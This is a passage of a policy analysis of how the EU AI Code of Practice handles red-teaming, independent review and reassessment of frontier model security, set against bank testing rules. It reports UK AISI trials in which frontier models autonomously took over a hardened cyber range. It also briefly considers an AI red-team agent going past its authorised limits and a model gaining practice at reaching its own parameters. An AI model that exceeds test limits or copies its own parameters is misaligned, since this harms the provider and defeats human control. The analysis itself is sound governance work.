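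An institution may use its own staff as testers if the authority approves, but it must hire external testers for every third test. Banks that the ECB classes as significant must always use external testers. The threat intelligence provider must always be external.

A public authority oversees each test from start to finish. It assigns a test manager and at least one alternate, approves the scope, the threat intelligence report and the attack plan, and can block the hiring of unsuitable testers. The testers report to the test manager at least weekly. For significant banks, the authority is the ECB, whose *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) allows it to end a test that breaks the rules and require the bank to repeat it.

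After the test, the authority issues an *attestation*, a document confirming that the institution carried out the test as the rules require. Authorities in other EU countries can then accept the test without repeating it. The attestation must give the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the active testing and the documents that the authority examined. It does not have to state whether the testers reached their targets, which goes in the summary for the authority. A bank could therefore hold much the same attestation whether its testers reached every target or none. The authority can also issue the attestation once it has the institution's plan for fixing the weaknesses, before the fixes are complete. Under recital 61 of DORA, an attestation should not be read as a supervisor's endorsement of the institution's security.

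A demanding test regime does not guarantee that the institutions under it are secure. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported that the ECB's latest supervisory review had found deficiencies at 92 percent of lenders. This figure does not measure how well threat-led testing works, because DORA has applied for less than two years and many of these banks may not have completed a mandatory test. Supervisors who look harder will also find more problems.

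### The bank rules beside the Code

| | Threat-led testing under DORA | Red-teaming under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Binding on selected institutions | Default measure, which a signatory may replace |
| Frequency | At least every three years, unless the supervisor changes this | "Frequent", as appropriate |
| Systems | Live production systems behind critical functions | No rule on live systems |
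| Attacker | At least three scenarios, drawing on outside intelligence | No required scenarios, but assurance must match the provider's Security Goal |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks | No minimum |
| Testers | Minimum experience; outsiders only for significant banks | No requirements |
| Defenders | Unaware of the test | No rule |
| Authority's role during the test | Approves the scope, intelligence and plan; receives weekly updates | None |
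| Afterwards | Replay, plan for fixes, attestation | No set procedure |

The Code specifies almost none of the details that the bank rules do. A signatory could warn its defenders in advance, have two of its own employees attack a test network for two weeks, and call this red-teaming. It would struggle to argue that the exercise had validated its access management, but neither it nor the AI Office could cite a rule that settled the question.

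The Code requires more in some respects. "Frequent" presumably means more often than every three years, and the rules on threat-led testing have no equivalent of the Code's bug bounties or personnel integrity tests. But this comparison somewhat understates the bank rules, because the broader programme under Article 24 fills some of the time between threat-led tests.

Most of the bank procedure would also work for AI developers. The ECB mentions telecommunications and utility companies as other possible users of the framework. An AI provider could follow the steps voluntarily, but it could not obtain an attestation unless a public authority adopted the framework for AI developers and supplied test managers.

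An AI version of the test should place more weight on whether the defenders stop the copying of the model's parameters in time. A provider that notices the theft after three hours has probably lost the parameters for good, whereas a bank may still be able to recover a fraudulent payment after that long.

A bank that expects a penalty whenever testers reach their target has a reason to prefer an easy test. The ECB tries to avoid this by treating the test as a chance to learn, with no pass or fail. The Commission also encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same institution during a test. The AI Office would face the same problem if it oversaw providers' red-teaming, because it can fine them. It could use separate staff for testing and enforcement, and approve the scope and attack plan in advance so that a provider could not make the test too easy.

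### Hard cases

Suppose a security firm sells a provider a "penetration test" that consists of running a scanner overnight. The scanner compares the provider's software with a database of known flaws and lists the matches. This is a vulnerability scan rather than a penetration test, because nobody has exploited anything. It does not show whether a flaw would let an intruder reach the model's parameters or whether other barriers would stop them. It may also miss mistakes specific to one company, such as a setting that gives every intern access to the parameters. Scans are cheap and worth running often, but a provider that wants a penetration test should ask for an account of what the testers did with the weaknesses they found.

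A provider might hire a capable red team but bar it from the production clusters, the groups of machines that train and run its models. This is a reasonable precaution, since an accident could ruin an expensive training run. The exercise is still red-teaming, because the testers imitate an attacker with a goal. But the clusters hold the models' parameters, so the exercise provides no evidence about the last barriers around those parameters. A test on a replica would help only if the replica had the same settings, staff and monitoring as the original.

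Banks face similar risks, but DORA still requires them to test live systems, with precautions. A provider that cannot accept live testing should limit its claims to the systems that the testers could attack. It could also name any function in scope that went untested, as the attestation for banks must.

An exercise that imitates a weaker attacker than the one named in the Security Goal can show that the provider does not meet the goal, but it is little evidence that the provider does. Suppose the goal names an organised criminal group and the exercise imitates a lone amateur. If the testers reach the marker file, the criminal group presumably could too. If they fail, the provider has learned very little about what the group could do.

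Many exercises will have this problem to some degree. Even the minimum for banks, three testers for 12 weeks, is only 36 person-weeks of work, while ten attackers working for three months would put in about 130. Leg-ups can make up only part of the difference.

The definitions of penetration testing and red-teaming do not require a human attacker. If a provider authorises an AI agent to attack a defined set of systems and the agent exploits the weaknesses it finds, this is a penetration test. The provider could probably afford to repeat it far more often than a test by people. However, an agent could not check the locks at a data centre, so it could not validate physical access management by itself.

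The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (ESAs) take a similar view in their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), which describes AI as a way to enhance red-teaming "in addition to existing technical and staff capabilities". Under the Commission's standards for banks, an AI agent could hardly replace the whole team, because the requirements on CVs and years of experience are written for human testers.

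Using an agent also makes it harder to enforce the limits of the exercise. A human tester who finds customer data should know to stop, but an agent might continue, so the provider needs technical barriers and a reliable way to shut the agent down. If the agent runs on the provider's own unreleased model, the exercise could give that model practice in accessing its own parameters. The provider would be wise to use a different model or keep records of the exercise out of the unreleased model's training data.

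The ESAs want testing methods to adapt to AI-assisted threats. As AI systems get better at attacks, a red team that doesn't use them will increasingly imitate a weaker attacker than the provider faces.

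## When outsiders must review a provider's security, and who counts as independent

A provider can use its own employees for red-teaming and for testing the integrity of its staff, but the first objective in Appendix 4.5 calls for "independent external validation" of whether the security mitigations work. This objective applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate", a condition that appeared in none of the three earlier drafts.

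### When a provider's expertise is "inadequate"

The Code does not specify who decides whether a provider's expertise is adequate. The provider has to judge this first, since it knows its own staff best, but it is less clear whether its judgement is final. Lawyers interpret EU rules by their wording, context and purpose, and prefer readings that give each provision some practical effect, a principle known as *effet utile*. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission department that includes the AI Office, uses these methods to interpret another part of the Code, and they work for this clause too.

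The wording suggests that the AI Office can disagree with a provider about the provider's expertise. When the drafters wanted signatories to make a choice, they said so, as in Measure 6.1, under which signatories "will define" their Security Goal. The condition about expertise contains no such words. It describes a fact about the provider, which the provider can get wrong. The principle of effet utile supports the same reading, because providers whose own judgment was final could avoid outside review simply by declaring themselves competent.

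But by the same principle, the Code can't be read as requiring every provider to get an outside review, because the condition would then have no effect. A provider can therefore skip outside review without breaching the Code if its own staff really are good enough.

They also need the right kind of expertise. The objective concerns validation, and engineers who design excellent encryption may never have tried to break into a data centre. The expertise should match the Security Goal too. A provider whose goal includes protecting against a foreign intelligence service needs people who know how such a service attacks, and fewer people know that than know how to stop ordinary criminals. Expertise can be adequate for some mitigations and not others. If a provider has superb network testers but nobody who knows about locks, guards or bribery, it would make sense to bring in outsiders for those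 areas only.

A provider with a skills gap can also hire someone who fills it, and the condition then no longer applies. The condition is narrow because it treats outside review as a way to obtain missing skills, which a new employee can supply without having an outsider's independence.

The duty to obtain assurance slightly limits the provider's choice of who tests its security. Suppose the team that built a provider's access system also tests it and declares it sound. The team has the expertise, so the condition does not require an outsider. But the builders may miss the same flaws in testing that they missed in building it, and they have a reason to want a good result, so the provider's confidence is not well justified. The provider should at least have a separate internal team do the testing.

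The provider could object that, under Appendix 4.5, it obtains assurance by achieving the listed objectives, and that the first of these does not apply to it. The Code's rule of interpretation counts against this objection, because Signatories recognise that all commitments and measures must be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues called such purposive interpretation "particularly important" given the pace of AI development. Interpreters can use that aim to decide what "assurance" requires where the text is unclear, but not to remove a condition that the drafters deliberately wrote. The rule therefore supports requiring a separate testing team more clearly than it supports requiring an external one.

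A provider that relies on the condition also faces a legal risk if its own experts miss an obvious security hole, because the Code "cannot discharge a duty" under the Act (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

### Arguments for and against the condition

One reason to limit outside review is that each additional person who knows where a provider's defences are weakest is someone else criminals can bribe or hack. Outside organisations are also targets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR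 believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it considered both near misses and increased its spending on security. METR holds information from several competing AI developers, so a successful attack on it could have harmed all of them.

Qualified reviewers may also be scarce. The ideal reviewer understands both the specialised hardware that runs large models and the methods of the best-resourced attackers, and does not already work for an AI company. If every provider had to hire from a small pool, some would get reviewers who knew less than their own staff.

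The first two arguments do not explain why the condition depends on expertise. Secrecy and access risk are at least as serious for a provider with a weak security team, yet the Code requires that provider to let outsiders in. Scarcity explains the condition better, because it makes sense to reserve scarce reviewers for the companies that need them most. But this argument holds only if reviewers contribute nothing but skill. The EU did not assume this about banks. Under DORA, banks that the ECB classes as significant must always use external testers, however good their own are.

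The condition also gives providers a reason to avoid outside reviews. A provider that commissions one because of the condition is in effect admitting that its security staff are not good enough, and few companies would want to tell that to a regulator that can fine them. A team that lacks expertise may also not realise it.

On balance, the case against the condition is stronger. The drafters could have made outside review the default and dealt with secrecy by controlling how reviewers work, for example by keeping them on the provider's premises and machines. This is feasible, since Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

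### Stricter rules for testing the model's behaviour

The Code takes almost the opposite approach to evaluations of how a model behaves. Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the provider's own teams, however expert those teams are. A provider is exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the Code. It is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators, such as through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

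| | Outside evaluators of the model (Appendix 3.5) | Outside reviewers of security (Appendix 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| When the provider needs them | By default | Only if its own expertise is inadequate |
| Duty to search for them | Yes, before relying on a shortage | None |
| Qualifications | Expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models | None listed |
| Reviewer's own security | Must have appropriate protocols | No specific rule |
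| Confidentiality | Must agree to protect commercial secrets they need to see | No specific rule |
| Access and information | Adequate for the evaluation, including technical details of the model where appropriate | No rule |
| Time | Enough for competent work; 20 business days suits most cases | No rule |
| If no outsider takes part | Provider must justify this in the Model Report | No explicit duty to explain |
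| Choice of outsider | Provider must explain it in the Model Report | No explicit duty to explain |

The same definition of "independent external" applies to security reviewers and model evaluators. When a provider passes on their reports, both also keep control over publishing their findings, as far as confidentiality duties allow.

The last two rows of the table matter most for enforcement. A provider that considers its expertise adequate has not replaced a listed measure, so it has no replacement to justify in its Model Report and could skip outside review without mentioning the decision. The AI Office could still ask about it, because signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management and provide them on request. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers make important safety judgements, such as when to stop testing,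 without having to disclose them as decisions. A provider's judgement that its security team is good enough to do without outsiders is similar.

The risk of giving outsiders access does not explain the difference between the two appendices. Model evaluators may need to see a model's internal calculations or use a version with most of its safeguards removed. The drafters recognised that this could endanger security and told signatories to take precautions, but they kept the requirement to use outside evaluators. A security reviewer may need less access to the model. In a red-team exercise with a marker file, for instance, the testers never open the parameters.

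The drafters may have thought that security testing needed less detailed rules because it is an older trade with its own qualifications. This would explain why the Code does not list qualifications for reviewers, but not why it requires reviews only under certain conditions.

In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, which took part in consultations on the Code, calls the two exceptions to the stricter rules "problematic" because they let signatories bypass external evaluation. It argues that models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. More generally, it objects that the Code leaves too many judgements to providers. Both criticisms apply more strongly to security reviews, because a provider does not have to show that it looked for a reviewer or that its systems resemble ones that passed a review.

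### What makes a reviewer independent

Under the Code's glossary, an "independent external" reviewer must not depend financially, operationally or managerially on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The reviewer must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions, supported by contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

The definition does not ban fees, and the reference to contracts suggests that the drafters expected providers to hire reviewers. A fee does not necessarily make a reviewer dependent. A firm with €200 million in annual revenue could easily absorb the loss of a €1 million client, but the same client would provide half the revenue of a ten-person firm earning €2 million. The glossary does not specify the point between these cases at which a reviewer becomes dependent. Under Anthropic's similar criteria, evaluators should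 not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026).

Independence is easier to assess by asking about each part of it separately. Whoever *selects* the reviewer can choose a lenient one, and whoever *pays* can threaten to stop. Whoever sets the *scope* can exclude the weakest systems. If only the security chief *sees the findings*, the board may never learn of them, and if the provider decides what the reviewer may *publish*, outsiders may see only favourable findings. The answers below describe typical arrangements.

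| | Internal audit team | Consultancy on retainer | Cloud supplier | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it? | The provider, ideally its board | The provider, often its security chief | The provider, mainly for its computers | The state, or the provider by invitation |
| Who pays? | The provider | The provider, through a recurring fee | The provider, as a customer | Taxpayers |
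| Who sets the scope? | The board or management | The contract | The supplier, for its own facilities | The agency if it has legal powers; otherwise both sides |
| Who sees the findings? | Management and the board | Whoever commissioned the work | The supplier, and the provider if the contract says so | The agency, and the provider if told |
| Who may publish? | The provider | Usually the provider | Usually the supplier | The agency, within secrecy rules |
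| Independent under the Code? | No | Depends on the fee and contract | Doubtful | Probably |

An internal audit team cannot be "independent external", because its members work for the provider. But if it reports directly to the board, it can be more independent of the security chief than a consultancy the chief hired. It can examine systems the chief would prefer not to have examined, which the consultancy may never get to see.

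Past work for a client, as well as the fee, can compromise the independence of a consultancy on retainer. Companies often ask the same firm to design their defences and later to review them, so the reviewers may have to criticise their colleagues' work. The glossary addresses this only by mentioning conflict-of-interest policies. A provider could reduce the problem by hiring a firm that has never advised it, paying the full fee in advance and letting the board choose the scope.

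A provider's cloud supplier should not review the physical security of the buildings where the provider's models run. The supplier would be examining its own guards and locks, and the provider may be one of its largest customers. The supplier's records are still valuable evidence for a reviewer, because it probably knows more than any other outsider about who enters the buildings. When a company such as Google runs its models in its own data centres, the supplier is not external.

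Government agencies do not need the provider's money, but they may need its cooperation. An agency without legal powers sees only what the provider agrees to show, and the provider can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. This could reduce the problem if the teams had a legal right to be there. Some agencies also have their own interests. An intelligence service that finds a flaw might prefer to exploit it, so a provider from another country would have good reason to keep that service out.

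### The assurance role in Measure 8.1

Even a provider that needs no outside security review has to give someone the task of checking its risk management. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

- *Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- *Ownership* belongs to the executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research.
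- *Support and monitoring* belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- *Assurance*, in point (4), belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or similar body whether the company's processes and measures are adequate.

The Code presumes that this allocation is sufficient, so a provider can organise itself differently if it can justify the result. Smaller companies can have the board carry out periodic assessments instead of appointing someone to the assurance role.

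The person responsible for assurance gets support from an internal audit function or equivalent, and from external assurance "as appropriate", so outside review is optional here too. The role covers all systemic risk management, so the head of internal audit might spend most of the year reviewing how the company evaluates its models and very little checking whether they could be stolen.

The assurance role could still help with the condition in Appendix 4.5. A security chief asked to judge whether the security team is good enough will probably say that it is. The head of internal audit has less reason to be generous and already reports to the board. This separation matters because the rule for the support and monitoring role bars only executives who run core activities that could produce systemic risk. The Code gives research and product development as examples, so a provider could argue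 that its security chief may also hold that role. The assurance role would then be the main internal check on the security chief's work.

A report by the Commission's DG CNECT, which the EU Publications Office released on 28 October 2026, is about how providers should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It covers all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which DG CNECT considers most in need of clarification. It combines legal analysis with a comparison of the measures to best practices in other safety-critical industries. Its recommendations are implementation priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

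The report covers how a company allocates responsibility, so its checklist cannot replace a standard for what a security review must examine or who is qualified to carry one out. A provider could allocate all four roles perfectly and still have a head of internal audit who cannot judge the quality of a penetration test.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's recent assessment of Anthropic shows what an outside review can achieve without an audit standard. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so it is not evidence about whether anyone could steal the company's models. But METR and Anthropic had to settle questions about access, payment and publication that would also arise in a security review.

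Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks, less than the minimum of 36 for a red-team test of a bank. The staff conducted about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes the computing power used for different kinds of training, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

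METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Taking no payment removes the most obvious threat to METR's independence, but not all of them, because METR uses access and credits from AI companies for its wider research, and a company could withdraw these after a critical report. METR also gives technical assistance to the AI Office, which regulates these companies.

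The main restriction was on publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence was withheld but cannot check it.

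METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August risk report under less favorable terms. Anthropic could veto that review entirely, but it made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). This is probably because the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. A reviewer who sees more can reach better conclusions but may be able to publish less of the evidence for them. The trade-off would be worse in a security review, because thieves could use an unredacted report to break in.

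METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the test scores. No standard specified which analysis to use or how much evidence was enough, so the headline figure depends on the judgement of the people who did the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of them shared that judgement, which implies that some did not.

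Comparing documents may have produced the most useful result for the public. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed that the public one sounded more definite. A security reviewer could similarly compare a provider's published claims with its internal test results.

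METR could also compare Anthropic's findings with a threshold the company had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside security review under the Code would have the same limitation. It could show that a provider had missed its Security Goal, but the provider would have chosen that goal itself.

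One of METR's own employees doubts that such work should be called auditing yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Security reviewers have an easier task. A provider can claim that ten professionals with €1 million could not copy its model's parameters, and a red team can try to disprove this. But reviewers lack agreement on how long the team must try, what it may attack and how much it must reveal afterwards.

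## When security must be assessed again

Reviewers and red teams examine a provider's defences for a few weeks, but the provider may rely on their findings for much longer. The Code sets dates for updating documents and reporting breaches, but almost none for repeating the tests.

### Why evidence about security ages

If a red team spends March trying to steal a provider's model and fails, by September that result is weaker evidence that the model is secure against theft, even if the testers did excellent work.

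One reason to reassess is that the provider has changed its systems by installing updates, connecting new tools and perhaps moving some machines. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that major technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Each fix makes the provider safer by closing a hole that the March testers may have missed, but new code can introduce new holes.

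Better tools can also reveal weaknesses in a system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using frontier models to search a staging version of its research platform for configuration mistakes. The search found a mistake, previously unknown to the institute, that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

Staff also change. Some of the people who passed an integrity test in March have left, and their replacements have never taken one. A new analyst may dismiss an alert that the previous one would have investigated.

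Meanwhile, attackers are improving. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If the March testers failed because they ran out of time, their result will therefore become outdated sooner than if they had found no weakness at all.

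Finally, a stronger model is more valuable to thieves. OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level lower, but rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at its launch in November 2026. Whoever stole GPT-6.2 Astra would gain a powerful tool for attacking others, so thieves have reason to spend more on stealing it than on its predecessor.

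### The December 2026 cyber-range result

A recent British experiment shows how quickly a good test result can become outdated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks by three OpenAI models on a *cyber range*, a simulated network for testing attackers. The range, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The work took five months. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no deliberate weak path for models to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further help.

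| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. In April, AISI had reported the first success on an earlier range, a small and weakly defended network. Claude Mythos Preview solved that range in three of ten attempts (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*).

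Another evaluator also found a large improvement between model generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in a test of attacks on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company's network in several ways:

- It had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to intrusions.
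- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, because they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- AISI had switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates.

AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what customers could do with the public versions. But AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the model could improve the results.

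The experiment's most important limitation for AI providers is that it had no defenders. A security team might notice and stop a 15-hour attack, so the experiment does not show that anyone could steal a provider's parameters for $168.

AISI's tests show that a result can go out of date when only the attacker changes. If AISI had tested only with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have recorded that the network withstood every attack, but the newer models succeeded in every completed run. A provider that tested its network with tools like GPT-5.6 Sol should therefore repeat the test once attackers can get much better ones, even if the last test was only a few months ago.

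It is unclear how soon that will happen. Safeguards on public models slow attackers down, and the attacks the NCSC has seen still rely on familiar weaknesses. A provider that handles the basics well may therefore have more time than AISI's result suggests. Evidence about locks and guards should stay valid longer than evidence about network defences, since AI agents cannot enter buildings. But Zero Energy followed many best practices and was still breached, so testing network defences once a year looks too infrequent for a provider of frontier models.

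### The Code's clocks and triggers

The Code combines fixed intervals with events that require earlier action.

| Duty | Fixed interval | Earlier trigger | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | 12 months, counted from a model's release | Reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework, or adherence to it, is materially undermined | Any updated Framework, within five business days of its confirmation |
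| Model Report update (Measure 7.6) | Six months for the provider's most capable models on the market, with exceptions | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the model's risks is materially undermined | The updated report, normally within five business days of its confirmation |
| Serious incident report (Measure 9.3) | None | A serious cybersecurity breach | A first report within five days, then updates and a final report |
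| Check on access to parameters (Appendix 4.3) | Six months | None | No separate report |
| Reviews, red-teaming and staff integrity tests (Appendix 4.5) | None, only "regular", "frequent" and "periodic" | None | No separate report on each test |

**Framework assessment.** The provider assesses whether its processes suit its models, now and over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed them. If it finds lapses that could recur, it must plan how to fix them. Samwald and colleagues give security mitigations that "have become or are likely to become materially less effective" as one reason to assess the Framework early. A provider that expects attackers to get better tools soon should therefore not wait for a break-in. But the Framework is a high-level document, and a provider could assess it without running any new penetration tests.

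A provider's Model Report must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If something materially undermines that justification, the provider must update the report and repeat the full risk assessment, though it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. A serious incident or near miss involving a *similar* model may trigger this, so a theft from one provider could require a competitor to update its own report. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the update, but if the provider is deliberately changing the model, it must finish before it offers the changed version on the market.

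A provider has five days to report a breach, starting when it becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The Code's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised *access* to parameters, so an intruder does not have to copy them. Measure 9.3 fits ordinary theft awkwardly, because it covers breaches to which the model's involvement "led", and a model does not usually cause its own theft. But the definition explicitly includes acts by "an unauthorised actor", which suggests that the drafters meant to cover thieves too. The limits of incident reporting are also disputed more generally. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

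### An unchanged model with weaker protection

A provider does not need to send the six-month update if the model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) and affordances have not changed since the last report. This exception seems to overlook security. For example, if a provider connected its research network to its much less secure office network, the model would be easier to steal even though the model itself had not changed.

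Whether the exception applies depends on the meaning of "affordances", which the glossary does not define. An appendix on "model affordances and other systemic risk sources" lists vulnerability to theft and poor infrastructure security, but does not specify which items are affordances. If these two are, weaker protection ends the exception. However, Measure 7.6 lists access to more tools and more computing power as examples of relevant changes. Both affect what the model can do, so it is more natural to read "affordances" as excluding security weaknesses. The provider in this example could therefore probably skip the six-month update.

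The exception removes only that fixed interval. The provider must still update the Model Report if the weaker protection materially undermines its justification. It must also have listed, in the original report, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If that list included "our mitigations no longer meet the Security Goal", the provider would find it hard to argue later that missing the goal did not matter. Weaker security mitigations are also a named trigger for the Framework assessment. Together, these duties should catch any serious weakening that the provider knows about.

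The two triggers for reassessment are much less likely to apply when the provider does not know about a weakening, because both require it to have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something is wrong. Those grounds often come from tests, so a provider that rarely tests its security will rarely have a reason to reassess it. Avoiding tests would eventually breach the duty to obtain assurance, but it is hard to say when. The annual Framework assessment would still take place, but the provider could carry it out by reviewing documents alone.

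Public evidence can fill part of this gap. In response to AISI's result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A provider that last tested its network with weaker tools would now struggle to claim that it had no reason to doubt that test, though it could still argue that the doubt was not "material".

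The six-month interval also misses some models altogether:

- *Older models.* It covers only the provider's most capable models on the market.
- *"Similarly safe or safer" models.* They are exempt from the interval, and the comparison with the reference model lists capabilities and safety mitigations but not security mitigations. A provider could store such a model less securely, although it would lose the exemption if it had reason to believe that this materially increased the risk.
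- *Unreleased models.* A provider does not owe a Model Report until it places a model on the market, even though its unreleased model may be the one that thieves want most. Commitment 6 still requires it to protect that model, and the Framework must take models in development into account.

### An 18-month example

Suppose a provider releases Model A on 1 March 2027 and its more capable successor, Model B, 11 months later.

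| Date | Event | What the provider must redo or report | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Model A's release | Confirm the Framework by 15 February; complete the full risk assessment before release; normally give the AI Office the Model Report by release | Which attackers to include in the Security Goal; how much testing is enough |
| 1 June 2027 | New data centre starts running Model A | Add the site to the registry of copies; apply the access controls and encryption there | Whether to red-team the site before using it; whether the Model Report needs an update |
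| 1 September 2027 | Six months pass with no change to Model A | Check access to the parameters; no six-month report update | Whether the new site changed the model's "affordances" |
| 15 October 2027 | Red team copies a marker file unnoticed | If the failure is material, assess the Framework, repeat the risk assessment and update the Model Report | Whether the failure is material; how quickly to finish; whether to restrict Model A meanwhile |
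| 1 February 2028 | Model B's release | Complete a full risk assessment and a Model Report covering Model B | Whether tests from Model A's time still count |
| 1 March 2028 | 12 months pass since Model A's release | Assess the Framework | Whether October's assessment restarted the 12 months |
| 10 July 2028 | Supplier reports a breach | Report within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that an intruder reached the parameters | When a suspicion becomes reasonable |

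**The new data centre.** The evidence gathered before release covers other buildings, so the provider needs new evidence about the guards and locks at the new data centre. The Code does not specify when the provider must obtain it. If the extra machines only let the provider serve more customers, its justification may still hold. But if they let Model A use more computing power for each answer, they could materially change what the model can do. The provider would then have to finish a new assessment and update the Model Report before offering the change to customers.

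The provider does not have to report the red-team exercise as a serious breach, because it authorised the testers and they copied only a harmless file. It might argue that its mitigations have not "become" less effective, because the weakness may have existed since March. But in that case its original risk assessment was inaccurate, which is also a reason to update the Model Report. The provider would struggle to call the failure immaterial if real thieves could have taken the parameters by the same route.

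If the risks are no longer acceptable, the provider must deal with them before it continues to offer the model. It might restrict access for a few days, fix the vulnerability and ask the testers to test again. The AI Office may not hear about the failure for some time, because the five-business-day deadline starts only when the provider confirms the updated report.

**The stronger successor.** The Framework must describe which security mitigations the provider needs at each tier of systemic risk. If Model B reaches a higher tier, the provider must put that tier's mitigations in place. It should do so well before February, because the parameters are worth stealing as soon as training makes them useful. The October retest is still evidence that the provider fixed that vulnerability, but the testers may have imitated weaker attackers than those Model B must be protected against.

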